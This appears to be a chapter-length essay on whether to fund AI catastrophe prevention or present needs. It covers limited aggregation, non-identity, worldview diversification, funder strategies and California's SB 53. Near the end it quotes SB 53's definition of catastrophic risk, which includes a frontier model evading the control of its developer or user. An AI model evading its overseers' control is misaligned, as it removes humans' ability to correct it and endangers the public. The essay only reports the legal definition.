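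With limited aggregation, the answer depends on whose claims we consider. On the *ex ante* approach, we consider each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. The child stands to gain almost her whole life, and each of the others stands to gain a one-in-100,000 chance of keeping theirs. Curran tests whether such small claims are relevant by imagining a man called Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Harry would be wrong to stay on his side to avoid a very small risk of being killed by a car. If so, a claim to be spared a tiny risk of death isn't relevant beside the claim of someone who is about to die, and the government should pay for the operation.

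The other approach, *ex post*, focuses on the people who will end up dead or alive, even though nobody can name them yet. If the measure is a set of crash barriers, each person's risk is separate from everyone else's, so the government can be almost certain that about a hundred people will live who would otherwise have died. Each has as strong a claim as the child, so the barriers take priority. But if the measure slightly reduces the risk of one disaster that would kill all 10 million, there is a 99.999% chance that it makes no difference to anyone's survival. Curran argues that we should discount each person's claim for this improbability before asking whether it is relevant. Each claim then shrinks to almost nothing, and the child again takes priority.

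| | Adding up expected benefits | Limited aggregation, ex ante | Limited aggregation, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk is separate | Safety measure | Child | Safety measure |
| Everyone lives or dies together | Safety measure | Child | Child |

In Curran's own example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Arthur can't tell the patients that he expects it to save anyone, because he is nearly certain that it won't. Curran concludes that people who are sceptical of aggregation should treat the patients. She thinks their scepticism even counts against permitting Arthur to fund the research. She assumes throughout that future people have the same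 sort of claims as people alive now, so the problem for longtermism doesn't come from valuing future people less. Schmidt and Barrett list Curran and Heikkinen (2022) among the philosophers who have applied non-aggregative views to longtermism.

The ex ante approach is hard to accept as a guide to public policy. Mogensen points out that it implies we should save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions, and he thinks nobody should take such a view seriously. It would also count against bednets, since most children who sleep under one would have survived without it. It can even put the hiring software above loss of control. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the programme officer's million would reduce each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about one in 100 million, which is roughly the risk of driving five miles.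 People drive further than that to job interviews, so they accept a larger risk for the sake of an interview. If we only compare one person's prospects with another's and never add up benefits across people, a single lost interview therefore outweighs the grant, even though the grant would save 80 of the people alive now in expectation.

The ex post approach still supports the vaccine and the bednets, because we can be confident that they will save someone. A critic of longtermism should therefore prefer it, but it also has odd results. Suppose a pill cures headaches but carries a one-in-10-million risk of death. If 100 million people with headaches take it, about ten will die. On the ex post approach, ten deaths outweigh any number of headaches, so we should ban the pill, even though every one of those people might reasonably want to take it and would run the same risk by driving 50 miles.

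One might defend catastrophe prevention by first asking which claims are relevant and only then discounting them for improbability. A claim to be spared death in an AI catastrophe would then be relevant beside a patient's, and 100 million such claims could outweigh those of ten patients even after the discount. Curran objects that, on this approach, we could never impose any risk of death, however small, for the sake of convenience. Suppose a new flight path would save many passengers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk of being hit by a falling plane. If we judge relevance first, the islander's claim to be spared death makes all the passengers' claims irrelevant.

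Greaves and MacAskill object that scepticism about aggregation would rule out some clear obligations. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could improve any other person's prospects only very slightly, but people in such cases can still be obliged to act. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives, as a donor might by choosing to benefit the far future.

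Curran says the claims are weak because our efforts reduce the risk so little, whether the risk is large or small. A very large reduction should therefore pass her test. Nobody has to accept a 5% risk of death to save a stranger, so if a treaty cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, their claims would be relevant and would easily outweigh those of ten patients. But if each billion dollars reduces the risk by only one in 100,000, it would take 5,000 billion-dollar grants to achieve as much. Someone who judged each grant alone would have to refuse all 5,000, even though they would have to support the same grants as a single programme.

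Curran accepts that her argument probably also counts against much of what governments do to prevent natural disasters, and that some people will see this as a reason to give up limited aggregation. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently tell us to save people like Jones and also allow us to work on catastrophic risks. Limited aggregation seems more trustworthy about trivial harms than about small chances of death.

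### People who would not otherwise exist

Mogensen agrees that limited aggregation doesn't settle the matter. He uses the Jones case only to show that the Stakes Principle is false, and thinks the non-identity problem is the bigger obstacle to deontic longtermism.

Suppose a woman called Hiroko has an infection that would cause any child she conceived now to be born blind. If she waits a year the infection will clear, and she will have a sighted child. Most people think she ought to wait. But a child conceived a year later, from a different egg and sperm, would be a different child. If Hiroko doesn't wait, her blind child can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed. (Like most people, Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well. He invites readers who disagree to substitute some other condition.)

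The same is true of any policy large enough to affect the distant future. Such a policy changes when people meet and conceive children, so after a few centuries almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. The policy may make the future much better without making any of these people better off than they would have been.

Mogensen accepts that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but he doubts that she has to. She would be free to have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and free to have no child if the only alternative were a sighted child. It would then be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. He admits that this isn't a proof, because similar reasoning fails in other cases. You may break a lunch appointment to save a life at great risk to yourself, and you may stay at home playing video games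 rather than take that risk, but you may not break the appointment to play video games. But people who think Hiroko must wait need to explain why, and Mogensen doesn't find the explanations offered so far convincing.

A longtermist could answer that one child's sight matters little compared with the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Mogensen replies by imagining that Hiroko faces the same choice again and again. If she may go ahead without waiting the first time, she may presumably do so every time, and the total difference in value can grow as large as we like. So even a huge difference in value wouldn't be enough to oblige her to wait. He adds that future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are. Most efforts to improve their lives would therefore replace people who are doing well with people who are doing even better, and an obligation is least plausible in such cases.

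He explains how so much value could fail to oblige anyone by distinguishing two things a reason can do. It can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, or require an act that would otherwise be optional. The chance to save a stranger at great personal risk justifies breaking the lunch appointment, but it doesn't require you to give up an afternoon of video games. If the value of additional happy lives can only justify acts, the far future could largely determine what is best without determining what we have to do. The programme officer would be free to put her million into the far future, but she would do nothing wrong by giving it to the banks.

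Climate change is the most serious problem for this view. Greaves and MacAskill point out that governments clearly ought to fight it, although most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born and climate policy will affect who they are. A defender could say that governments owe this only to people alive now and their children, but that leaves out most of the harm. A more promising idea, which Schmidt and Barrett report many political philosophers accept, is that we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some minimum standard, or in conditions that violate their rights. This would give us a duty to prevent a lasting dictatorship that used AI to stay in power, but not a duty to make sure that future people exist, since we wrong no future people if nobody is born.

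Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and the non-identity problem doesn't weaken their claims. Mogensen's argument is about raising the average quality of future lives, so it doesn't affect whatever duty we have to protect people who already exist.

### What it costs to reject longtermism

Some critics go further than Mogensen and deny even that helping the far future is better. Some hold that longtermism would be false whatever the facts were, even if we had good ways of helping vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *How to neglect the long term* that they have to give up principles that are very hard to deny.

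One of his arguments uses an example with only five people. Asha is alive now. If we spend our resources on her, she will have a great life, and Ben and Cara will later have okay lives. If we spend them on the future, Asha will have an okay life, and Dan and Eve will later exist instead of Ben and Cara and have great lives. In the table, 1 stands for a great life, 0 for an okay one and a dash for someone who never exists.

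| Outcome | Asha | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Favour the future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison case | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The comparison case and the outcome that favours the future both contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good if an outcome's value doesn't depend on who has which life. The comparison case is also better than the outcome that favours the present, because it contains the same people, Ben is better off and nobody is worse off. Favouring the future is therefore better than favouring the present.

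To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to reject one of three principles: that it doesn't matter who has the good lives, that making someone better off and nobody worse off always improves things, or that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Many critics would reject the first, because they think people alive now have special importance. Wilkinson shows that this isn't enough, because a longer version of the argument replaces that principle with the much weaker assumption that we can always compare two outcomes that contain the same number of people.

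Wilkinson then adds risk to the comparison. Suppose one option gives everyone in the future a great life for certain, and another gives them a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. If a fantastic life is good enough, the gamble gives each of them a higher expected level of wellbeing, and it changes nothing for people alive now. If an option is better whenever it improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's, the gamble is better than the certain great lives, which are better than a certain benefit to people alive now. So even a one-in-1,000 chance of improving the far future can be better than that benefit. A critic could doubt that any life could be so much better than a great one. But Wilkinson has a further argument with different premises, and anyone who rejects one of those may have to accept that events in ancient Egypt can affect which of today's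 options is better.

These results make it hard to dismiss longtermism without looking at the facts. They don't show that any real project has a one-in-1,000 chance of improving the far future. Wilkinson also says his claim is about what is better, not what we ought to do, so someone could accept all his principles and still free Jones.

### Debts, rights and relationships

So far the choice has been about whom to help, but people also have duties because of what they have done. Suppose the company that made the hiring software agrees that it wronged 50 applicants and owes each of them $1,000. Before the payments go out, a director suggests giving the $50,000 to AI safety instead. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a billion future lives for a billion dollars, the donation would save 50,000 lives in expectation, while each applicant would lose only $1,000.

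The director's plan would be wrong for the same reason that a driver who dents your car can't settle the matter by buying bednets instead of paying you. Schmidt and Barrett distinguish duties owed to someone in particular from a general duty to do good. Justice may also require that the compensation come from the wrongdoer, not just from anyone. The applicants have a claim against the company, even if another use of the money would do more good. They have no such claim against the programme officer, because she had nothing to do with the software. She may turn down a project to compensate them as too small, but the company has to pay them before it gives anything away.

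The stakes-sensitivity argument is compatible with this if it applies only to money that a person is free to give. Greaves and MacAskill defend it most confidently for a fixed charitable budget, and the company's $50,000 isn't part of one. To extend the argument to debts, a longtermist would have to say that keeping $1,000 from each of 50 people is a minor wrong that very large stakes can override. That might be true if the money would certainly prevent a catastrophe. It is much less plausible if the money has a one-in-two-billion chance of doing so, because any debtor could then use some remote danger as an excuse not to pay.

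Rights also limit what people may do about the larger risk. A government might reduce the chance of losing control of AI by imprisoning researchers without trial to slow a dangerous project. But the first premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument covers only cases where no serious side-constraint applies. In a footnote on whether good long-term effects could justify the guillotine, Greaves and MacAskill say that some constraints are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good.

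Relationships may create further duties. Some philosophers think we owe distributive justice only to people who live under the same coercive institutions, such as courts and tax offices, or who cooperate with us for mutual benefit. Schmidt and Barrett think such ties are probably weaker between generations and may disappear in the distant future. On that view, a minister has a duty to her own citizens, including those the hiring software marked down, that she doesn't have to people a million years from now.

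Appeals to justice don't always favour the present, though. If you could end the injustices in a distant country by pressing a button, you ought to press it even if you had no ties to anyone there. Schmidt and Barrett take this to suggest a general duty to promote justice, and most of the injustice we could prevent may lie in the future. Reducing present injustice and protecting the future can also coincide, since some work on AI safety might reduce discrimination by algorithms now.

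### Neglecting people alive now

A longtermist donor who skips bednets once has probably broken no duty to anyone. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, worries about donors doing this repeatedly. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is a better use of money than bednets every time anyone compares the two. If enough donors and governments acted on that comparison for long enough, less and less money would reach the people who most need it, particularly in poor countries. Hupfer calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection and describes the likely result as "systemic neglect". Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, similarly argues that utilitarianism seems to imply that duties to the far future override any duty to help people in extreme poverty, although philosophers have long assumed that it directs us to give to them.

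Longtermists typically answer that their projects do no serious harm in the near term. Hupfer accepts that a single grant may harm nobody, but she compares the pattern of grants to a law that doesn't mention a minority group but gradually diverts resources from it to its neighbours. After ten years the group is much worse off, and we could reasonably say that the law has seriously harmed it. She thinks this leaves longtermists with a dilemma. If they say that causing serious harm is always wrong, they can't keep putting the future first. If they say that high enough stakes can override the ban on serious harm, the ban will never protect anyone, because the trillions of future lives at stake will always be enough to override it.

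The comparison with the law is weaker when the money was a gift. A donor who stops supporting a charity disappoints the people it served but doesn't take away anything they were entitled to, as a government may when it diverts public money. The comparison is much stronger if the money was owed, as it may be to former colonies. Schmidt and Barrett mention that many of these still struggle with dysfunctional institutions that their colonisers set up. If a rich country owes repair for that, spending the money on the far future instead is like the software company's donation, but on a larger scale.

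Money might shift away from people alive now more slowly as the best long-term projects ran out of useful ways to spend it. But if AI safety spending starts out 5,000 times as effective as bednets, its returns could fall a thousandfold and it would still be five times as effective. Anyone who wants to protect people alive now therefore has to reserve some of the money for them, however large the future may be.

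## How much should go to the concerns that do not come first?

Someone who reserves part of a budget for people alive now still has to decide how large that part should be, and ranking the problems doesn't tell her. A foundation that puts loss of control first and biased hiring software second could reasonably give the second problem nothing, 1% of its money or even the whole of its next grant. The right amount depends largely on how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as a field gets more money. (This applies only to money that the funder doesn't already owe to someone.)

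### Constant and diminishing returns

Suppose a dollar does 3 units of good on one problem and 2 on another, however much each already receives. Moving a dollar from the first to the second then loses a unit of good, so the whole budget should go to the first. Few problems have constant returns like this. Cash grants to very poor people come close, because the ten-thousandth family needs the money about as much as the first did. In a research field, though, funders usually support the best projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones.

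If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the good done by the next dollar spent on a problem is proportional to the problem's weight divided by the money it already receives. Cotton-Barratt argues that we should expect roughly logarithmic returns when we don't know how hard a problem is. If two problems with weights of 99 and 1 received the same amount, the next dollar would do 99 times as much good on the first as on the second.

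Suppose, with invented figures, that loss of control has a weight of 99 and already receives $50 million a year, while biased hiring software has a weight of 1 and receives $0.1 million. At those levels of funding, extra money does good at these rates:

Loss of control: 99 ÷ 50 = 1.98 units per million dollars

Hiring software: 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 units per million dollars

The next dollar does about five times as much good if it is spent on the hiring software. This advantage shrinks as the software's funding grows, and it disappears at about $0.5 million, when 1 ÷ R = 1.98, where R is that funding in millions of dollars.

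A new donor with $1 million should therefore give about the first $405,000 to work on hiring software, then split the rest 99 to 1 between loss of control and hiring software. This puts 41% of her money into a problem with 1% of the total weight, because earlier donors gave it so little. If she had controlled all $51.1 million from the start, she would have given hiring software only 1%, and it would have received the same total of about $511,000. A donor with only $400,000 should give all of it to hiring software, even if he agrees that loss of control is much more important.

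### When the smaller share disappears

The next dollar should not go to the hiring software if others already fund enough of the work. If employers' own audits brought its funding to $600,000, a new donor should give it nothing until loss of control received $59.4 million. A larger gap in weight would have the same effect. If loss of control had 1,000 times the weight of the hiring software, the ideal funding for the hiring software would be $50,000, and it already receives twice that.

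The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which makes the good done by the next dollar proportional to 1/R. But in 2021 it assumed that returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends health programmes, and used 1/R^0.375 instead.

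Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, guessed in *Worldview Diversification (2016)* that giving ten times as much in fields such as AI safety and farm animal welfare would do only about twice as much good. His guess falls between the other two assumptions. If it held at every level of funding, the exponent would be about 0.7. The table applies each assumption to both problems, keeping the weights at 99 and 1.

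| Assumption about returns | Fall in the next dollar's value when funding doubles | Ideal funding for hiring software if loss of control gets $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | $0 |
| GiveWell curve | 23% | $240 |
| Karnofsky's guess | 38% | $70,000 |
| Logarithmic | 50% | $505,000 |

On the GiveWell curve, with the same weights and budgets, the next dollar does nearly ten times as much good on loss of control. So a funder can't assume that a problem with 1% of the weight should get 1% of the money. She needs some idea of how quickly returns fall in each field, but nobody has good data on this for loss of control.

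The logarithmic curve is also misleading when a field has almost no money. As R approaches zero, the value of the next dollar grows without limit, so any unfunded problem would get money under the formula, even a hopeless one. But a project often needs a minimum sum to achieve anything. For example, a tenth of an auditor's salary may not pay for enough work to find any biased software.

Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, study how to divide a fixed budget when each project's returns first increase and then diminish. This often happens when the money buys a chance of success, as in research and development. If the budget is small enough, it is best to put all of it into one project. A small foundation may therefore be right to fund only its first choice, even if a large one with the same values should fund several.

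### Would advanced AI make other work pointless?

The strongest claim against splitting money between AI and other problems is that AI will soon make work on the others useless. This goes further than 80,000 Hours' case for putting AI first, because a problem that comes second can still deserve some money.

One optimistic reason for the claim is that spending money on malaria now may be foolish if a superintelligent system that does what people want will be able to eradicate it. But a bednet lasts about three years, so nets handed out today would provide their full benefit even if such a system arrived in five years. Projects that take decades to pay off would lose much more of their value. A study of how to build clinics in a poor country is probably wasted if AI changes the best plan next year, though it could be very useful if the change takes twenty years. Research that AI will soon do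 better and more cheaply also loses value.

Many problems need more than an invention. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but political changes in the United States have cut the money and infrastructure that got them to patients. In farming, AI might design meat grown from cells that costs less than chicken. But meat companies would also use AI to make factory farms more profitable, and an AI system that follows its customers' wishes wouldn't close farms whose meat they want to buy. Optimists reply that investors could build enough factories for the new meat within a couple of years. Critics concede that building the factories may not be the main obstacle, but they still expect laws and people's tastes to get in the way. Malaria is a better candidate for an AI solution because no industry would use AI to defend the disease.

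Other people think AI will make current work useless because it will kill everyone. Toby Ord once estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. On that estimate, work on other problems keeps its value in nine cases out of ten. Even in the tenth, a child saved by a bednet this year might live for decades before the catastrophe. The threat would make other work nearly worthless only if the catastrophe were both very likely and very near.

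A more cautious suggestion is to save the money until we know what AI has changed. The same reasoning would count against much of the work on AI, since a safety test written for today's systems may not suit later ones. A field that stops hiring while it waits also loses the people who would know what to do later. And predictions of total change can be wrong. In 1951 Bertrand Russell thought that, unless something unforeseeable happened, nuclear weapons would lead by the end of the century to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter.

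These replies show that other work can be useful, but not that it deserves the next dollar. Work on AI might do much more good, and critics of the argument accept that they haven't ruled this out. A more moderate claim is that advanced AI reduces the value of other work by 50% to 90%. In the example with logarithmic returns, a 70% reduction would leave the hiring software with 3 units of good per million dollars, still ahead of the 1.98 for loss of control. A 90% reduction would leave it with 1 unit, and it would get no funding. So even the moderate claim could eliminate the smaller share if the true reduction is large enough.

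But the same reduction can't apply to every project, because AI makes some of them more valuable. Making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons does only modest good while few people know how to use them. If AI supplies that knowledge, controlling the ingredients matters much more. If AI is about to make a cruel farming method cheap, a campaign to ban that method could also prevent far more suffering than it otherwise would.

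AI might also lock in present attitudes, for instance if powerful systems learned to treat animal suffering as unimportant and then shaped farming for generations. Changing those attitudes beforehand would then be worth more than it seems today. Work on biased hiring software could also become more valuable if one system was about to replace recruiters at thousands of firms. Sceptics reply that taking AI into account seldom makes a good idea look much better. They may be right about most projects, but a funder can find the exceptions only by assessing each project individually.

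The prospect of advanced AI can even be a reason to spend more on health now. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives this as a secondary reason for spending faster. If people manage the transition safely, the world could become far richer and need less health charity. A donor with a fixed health budget should then spend more of it while people still need the help.

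### Worldview diversification

Splitting a budget by marginal value requires a common unit, such as lives saved. A funder who is unsure which unit is right can use worldview diversification, dividing the money among several moral outlooks instead of spending it all on the one that seems best. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four such outlooks. One favours measurable gains in health and income, often for the world's poorest people. The other three focus on preventing global catastrophes, speeding up scientific progress, and including animals in our moral concern.

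The choice between helping people and helping farm animals can depend heavily on how much an animal's life counts. Karnofsky worked with estimates that GiveWell's top charity could save a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against cages could produce the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none, and more data about cages won't settle which of these weights is right.

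The funder could instead weight the value each outlook assigns to a cause by her confidence in that outlook. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that theories with very high stakes can then dominate the decision. Suppose she is 90% confident in an outlook that favours bednets, and 10% confident in one on which AI safety does 5,000 times as much good. If the two outlooks' units are comparable, AI safety does more than 500 times as much good as bednets in expectation. With constant returns, she would spend everything on AI safety, following an outlook she thinks is probably wrong.

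*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* reaches a similar result for a funder who is unsure how much good her money would do in each cause. If she maximises expected value, she puts everything into one cause, but if she follows a minimax rule, which guards against the worst case, she splits the budget. So part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the worst case.

Diminishing returns can justify a split even for someone who does maximise expected value. Karnofsky imagines ten outlooks, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose that putting a tenth of the budget into any of the nine ordinary ones does 1 unit of good. If ten times as much money does only twice as much good, the totals are:

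Everything to the best outlook: 5 × 2 = 10 units

A tenth to each: 5 + 9 = 14 units

Splitting gives the higher total in this example, but if the best outlook were ten times as good as the others, concentrating would give 20 units and splitting 19. Karnofsky accepts that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, and many longtermists think AI safety has an advantage that large.

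He also argues from fairness. Before any of them knew who would become rich, people with different values might agree that whoever got most of the money would spend some of it on what the others cared about. By his rough figures, someone who kept a tenth of a fortune for her own cause would still achieve half as much for it as if she had kept it all, while the others would gain a great deal.

Coefficient Giving's main reason for diversifying is now the difficulty of comparing values. It also cites practical benefits: having staff in several fields makes it easier to change course, and lessons from one field sometimes help in another. It says smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area.

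One objection is that the shares are arbitrary. Coefficient Giving says that it has no precise formula for them and allocates money partly by how credible it finds each outlook. The split also depends on which outlooks are listed. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* supports diversification but argues that Open Philanthropy's list at the time didn't justify its substantial support for ordinary global health charities. The list had two outlooks focused on the near term, one of which included animals, and a third focused on the long term. If a funder split her money equally among those three, a cause favoured by one of them would get a third, and adding a fourth outlook that also favoured it would raise its share to a half.

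Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that fixed annual shares can leave a funder worse off by every standard she cares about. Suppose that AI safety has few good proposals this year and many next year, while health has the opposite luck. She could do better by moving $1 million towards health this year and $1 million back next year:

| Change | Health | AI safety |
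|---|---|---|
| This year, $1 million moves to health | +10 units | −2 units |
| Next year, $1 million moves to AI safety | −4 units | +5 units |
| Total | +6 units | +3 units |

Both causes gain, so she doesn't need to know how many units of health equal a unit of AI safety. Saying that the two kinds of good are incomparable therefore doesn't answer Sempere's objection. She could answer it by letting the two sides trade, but Sempere points out that the terms would depend on arbitrary factors such as which negotiator was more stubborn. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative values directly, though he admits such estimates are still very rudimentary for long-term causes.

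Trades over time also carry the risk that one side won't repay the other. If the AI side borrowed from health and a new pandemic then threatened, it might decide that keeping the money mattered more than keeping its promise. A single foundation can enforce the deal, but separate donors would find that harder. The objection is strong against rigid shares but weaker against a funder who adjusts them as opportunities change.

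### What Coefficient Giving funds

Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its spending on AI and biosecurity. Its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grants rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* estimated that it was on track for more than $1 billion that year, after committing $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million in 2026.

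It gives two main reasons for speeding up. Advanced AI may arrive within a few years, and new donors may soon bring much more money, which organisations can use well only if they have already started growing. It still hedges, with one team planning for AI that arrives very soon and others whose work covers a range of dates.

Funding for health has grown too. At the end of 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and in July it raised this to $1 billion. It calls the increase a one-off surge, so the figure is weak evidence about later years. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports grants of $418 million from all donors in 2025 and projects that the 2026 total will approach or pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, $276 million given jointly with GiveWell, pays for bednets in the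 Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new organisation that does alignment research.

Based on these figures, AI safety and GiveWell's programmes will probably each get about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving also funds other health work, science and farm animal welfare, so this isn't an even split of its whole budget. The similar amounts also don't show that it thinks the two problems are equally important. It says staff time is the main limit on its impact in AI safety, whereas it can give GiveWell a very large sum with little extra administration. Many of GiveWell's grants also pay for vaccines, nets and other direct services, which are easier to expand than research.

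Within health, Coefficient Giving tries to spend so that the last dollar does equal good in every project. It used to fund health projects only if they saved a year of healthy life for about $50, and it now accepts $100. GiveWell's standard was still somewhat stricter than the new one, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good. Coefficient Giving expects the billion dollars for GiveWell to bring the two standards closer together.

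Open Philanthropy doesn't use the same test to compare health with AI safety, because it doubts that the two can be measured in a common unit. The split between them is a matter of judgement. In an earlier account of the process, Open Philanthropy said that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund the foundation Good Ventures, would make the final decision.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the expected money may never come. The amount depends on the price of very volatile assets, how much of them their owners give away, and how much of that goes to health. If the money doesn't come, charities that expanded this year may have to shrink again. Coefficient Giving accepts this risk because it thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

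### 80,000 Hours' turn to advanced AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched and promoted careers in other fields. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new work would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its top-ranked problem stayed the same, but the share of its effort going to that problem rose sharply.

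80,000 Hours gave three reasons. AGI could arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier. People have a chance to influence AGI before governments and companies settle the laws and norms. The organisation also thought it was well placed to help more people take that chance, but it lacked the staff to cover AI properly and keep researching everything else.

80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast back a little. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030, and it now says "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours still finds 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and it gives neither period a probability above 50%. The case for focusing on AI still holds if AGI arrives a few years later, but it is less urgent, and slower projects in other fields have more time to produce results.

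80,000 Hours has cut its work on other causes unevenly, because some of that work takes less time and effort away from AI than the rest. It expects to publish hardly any articles on other topics, since their writers could have written about AI instead. Its job board still lists jobs in other fields, because listing them takes little away from the search for AI jobs, but they must now meet a higher standard. Its old articles stay online, and it went ahead with a general career guide that was nearly finished.

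80,000 Hours calls the change a bet that may not pay off, and it doesn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. It accepts that its departure will leave other causes more neglected. It sees room for new groups to advise people on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security, and points to existing ones such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. If career advice has diminishing returns, as research does, the next adviser to join one of those groups will do more good than she would have before 80,000 Hours left.

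## Where do laws and AI companies draw the line?

80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving can change their minds about a risk whenever the evidence changes, so neither needs an exact line between significant and insignificant. A law does need a line, because companies have to know in advance which risks create a duty, and a court may later have to decide whether a company met it. Lawmakers therefore define a significant risk by something people can check, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a list of uses, even though philosophers can doubt that any fixed threshold is right.

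### The benzene case

American judges faced this problem decades before anyone wrote a law about AI. Benzene, a chemical found in petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA relied on a policy for carcinogens that required industry to prove some level of exposure was safe, and didn't try to show that ten parts per million was dangerous.

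In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality rather than a majority, concluded that Congress had wanted to eliminate significant harm, not to make workplaces absolutely safe, so OSHA had to find a "significant risk" before it could act.

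Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't a significant risk. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to judge the cases in between because the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

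The test involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. A worker's chance of dying can be as low as one in a thousand and still be a significant risk. That is separate from how likely it is, given the evidence, that a significant risk exists. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality said OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk.

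Loss of control might pass on the first probability and fail on the second. Even the more sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or almost four in a thousand. If they are right, the danger is larger than the one in Stevens's petrol example. But an agency bound by the same rule would have to defend that figure in court, and forecasts of something that has never happened are much weaker evidence than medical studies of workers. Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, but that would help the agency less with loss of control because reputable scientists disagree about whether it could happen at all.

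His water example also has an awkward feature. The odds of one in a billion are for a single drink. If 200 million people have five drinks of tap water a day, they have a billion drinks between them, and

1,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 1 death a day, or 365 a year.

Chlorine prevents far more deaths than that by killing germs, so nobody should stop using it. But 365 deaths a year would usually be worth a regulator's attention, even though each drink is about as safe as anything people do. Whether the risk looks significant depends on whether one measures it per glass or across the whole water supply. The same difficulty arises in the new AI laws.

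### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted a law on the most advanced AI models in September 2025, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, sets out its definition of "catastrophic risk". The risk must be "foreseeable and material". A frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident the model must have done one of three things:

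- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last requirement excludes some very serious harms. Suppose a hospital relies on a frontier model to set drug doses, and an error kills 60 patients in one night. The toll is above the threshold of 50, but the deaths wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53 because the model didn't help with a weapon, escape anyone's control or do anything that would be murder if a human did it.

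SB 53 requires planning and reporting for catastrophic risks, rather than a ban. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers have to report certain incidents within 15 days. Because these duties are fairly light, it is easier to accept a threshold for catastrophic risk that nobody can justify precisely.

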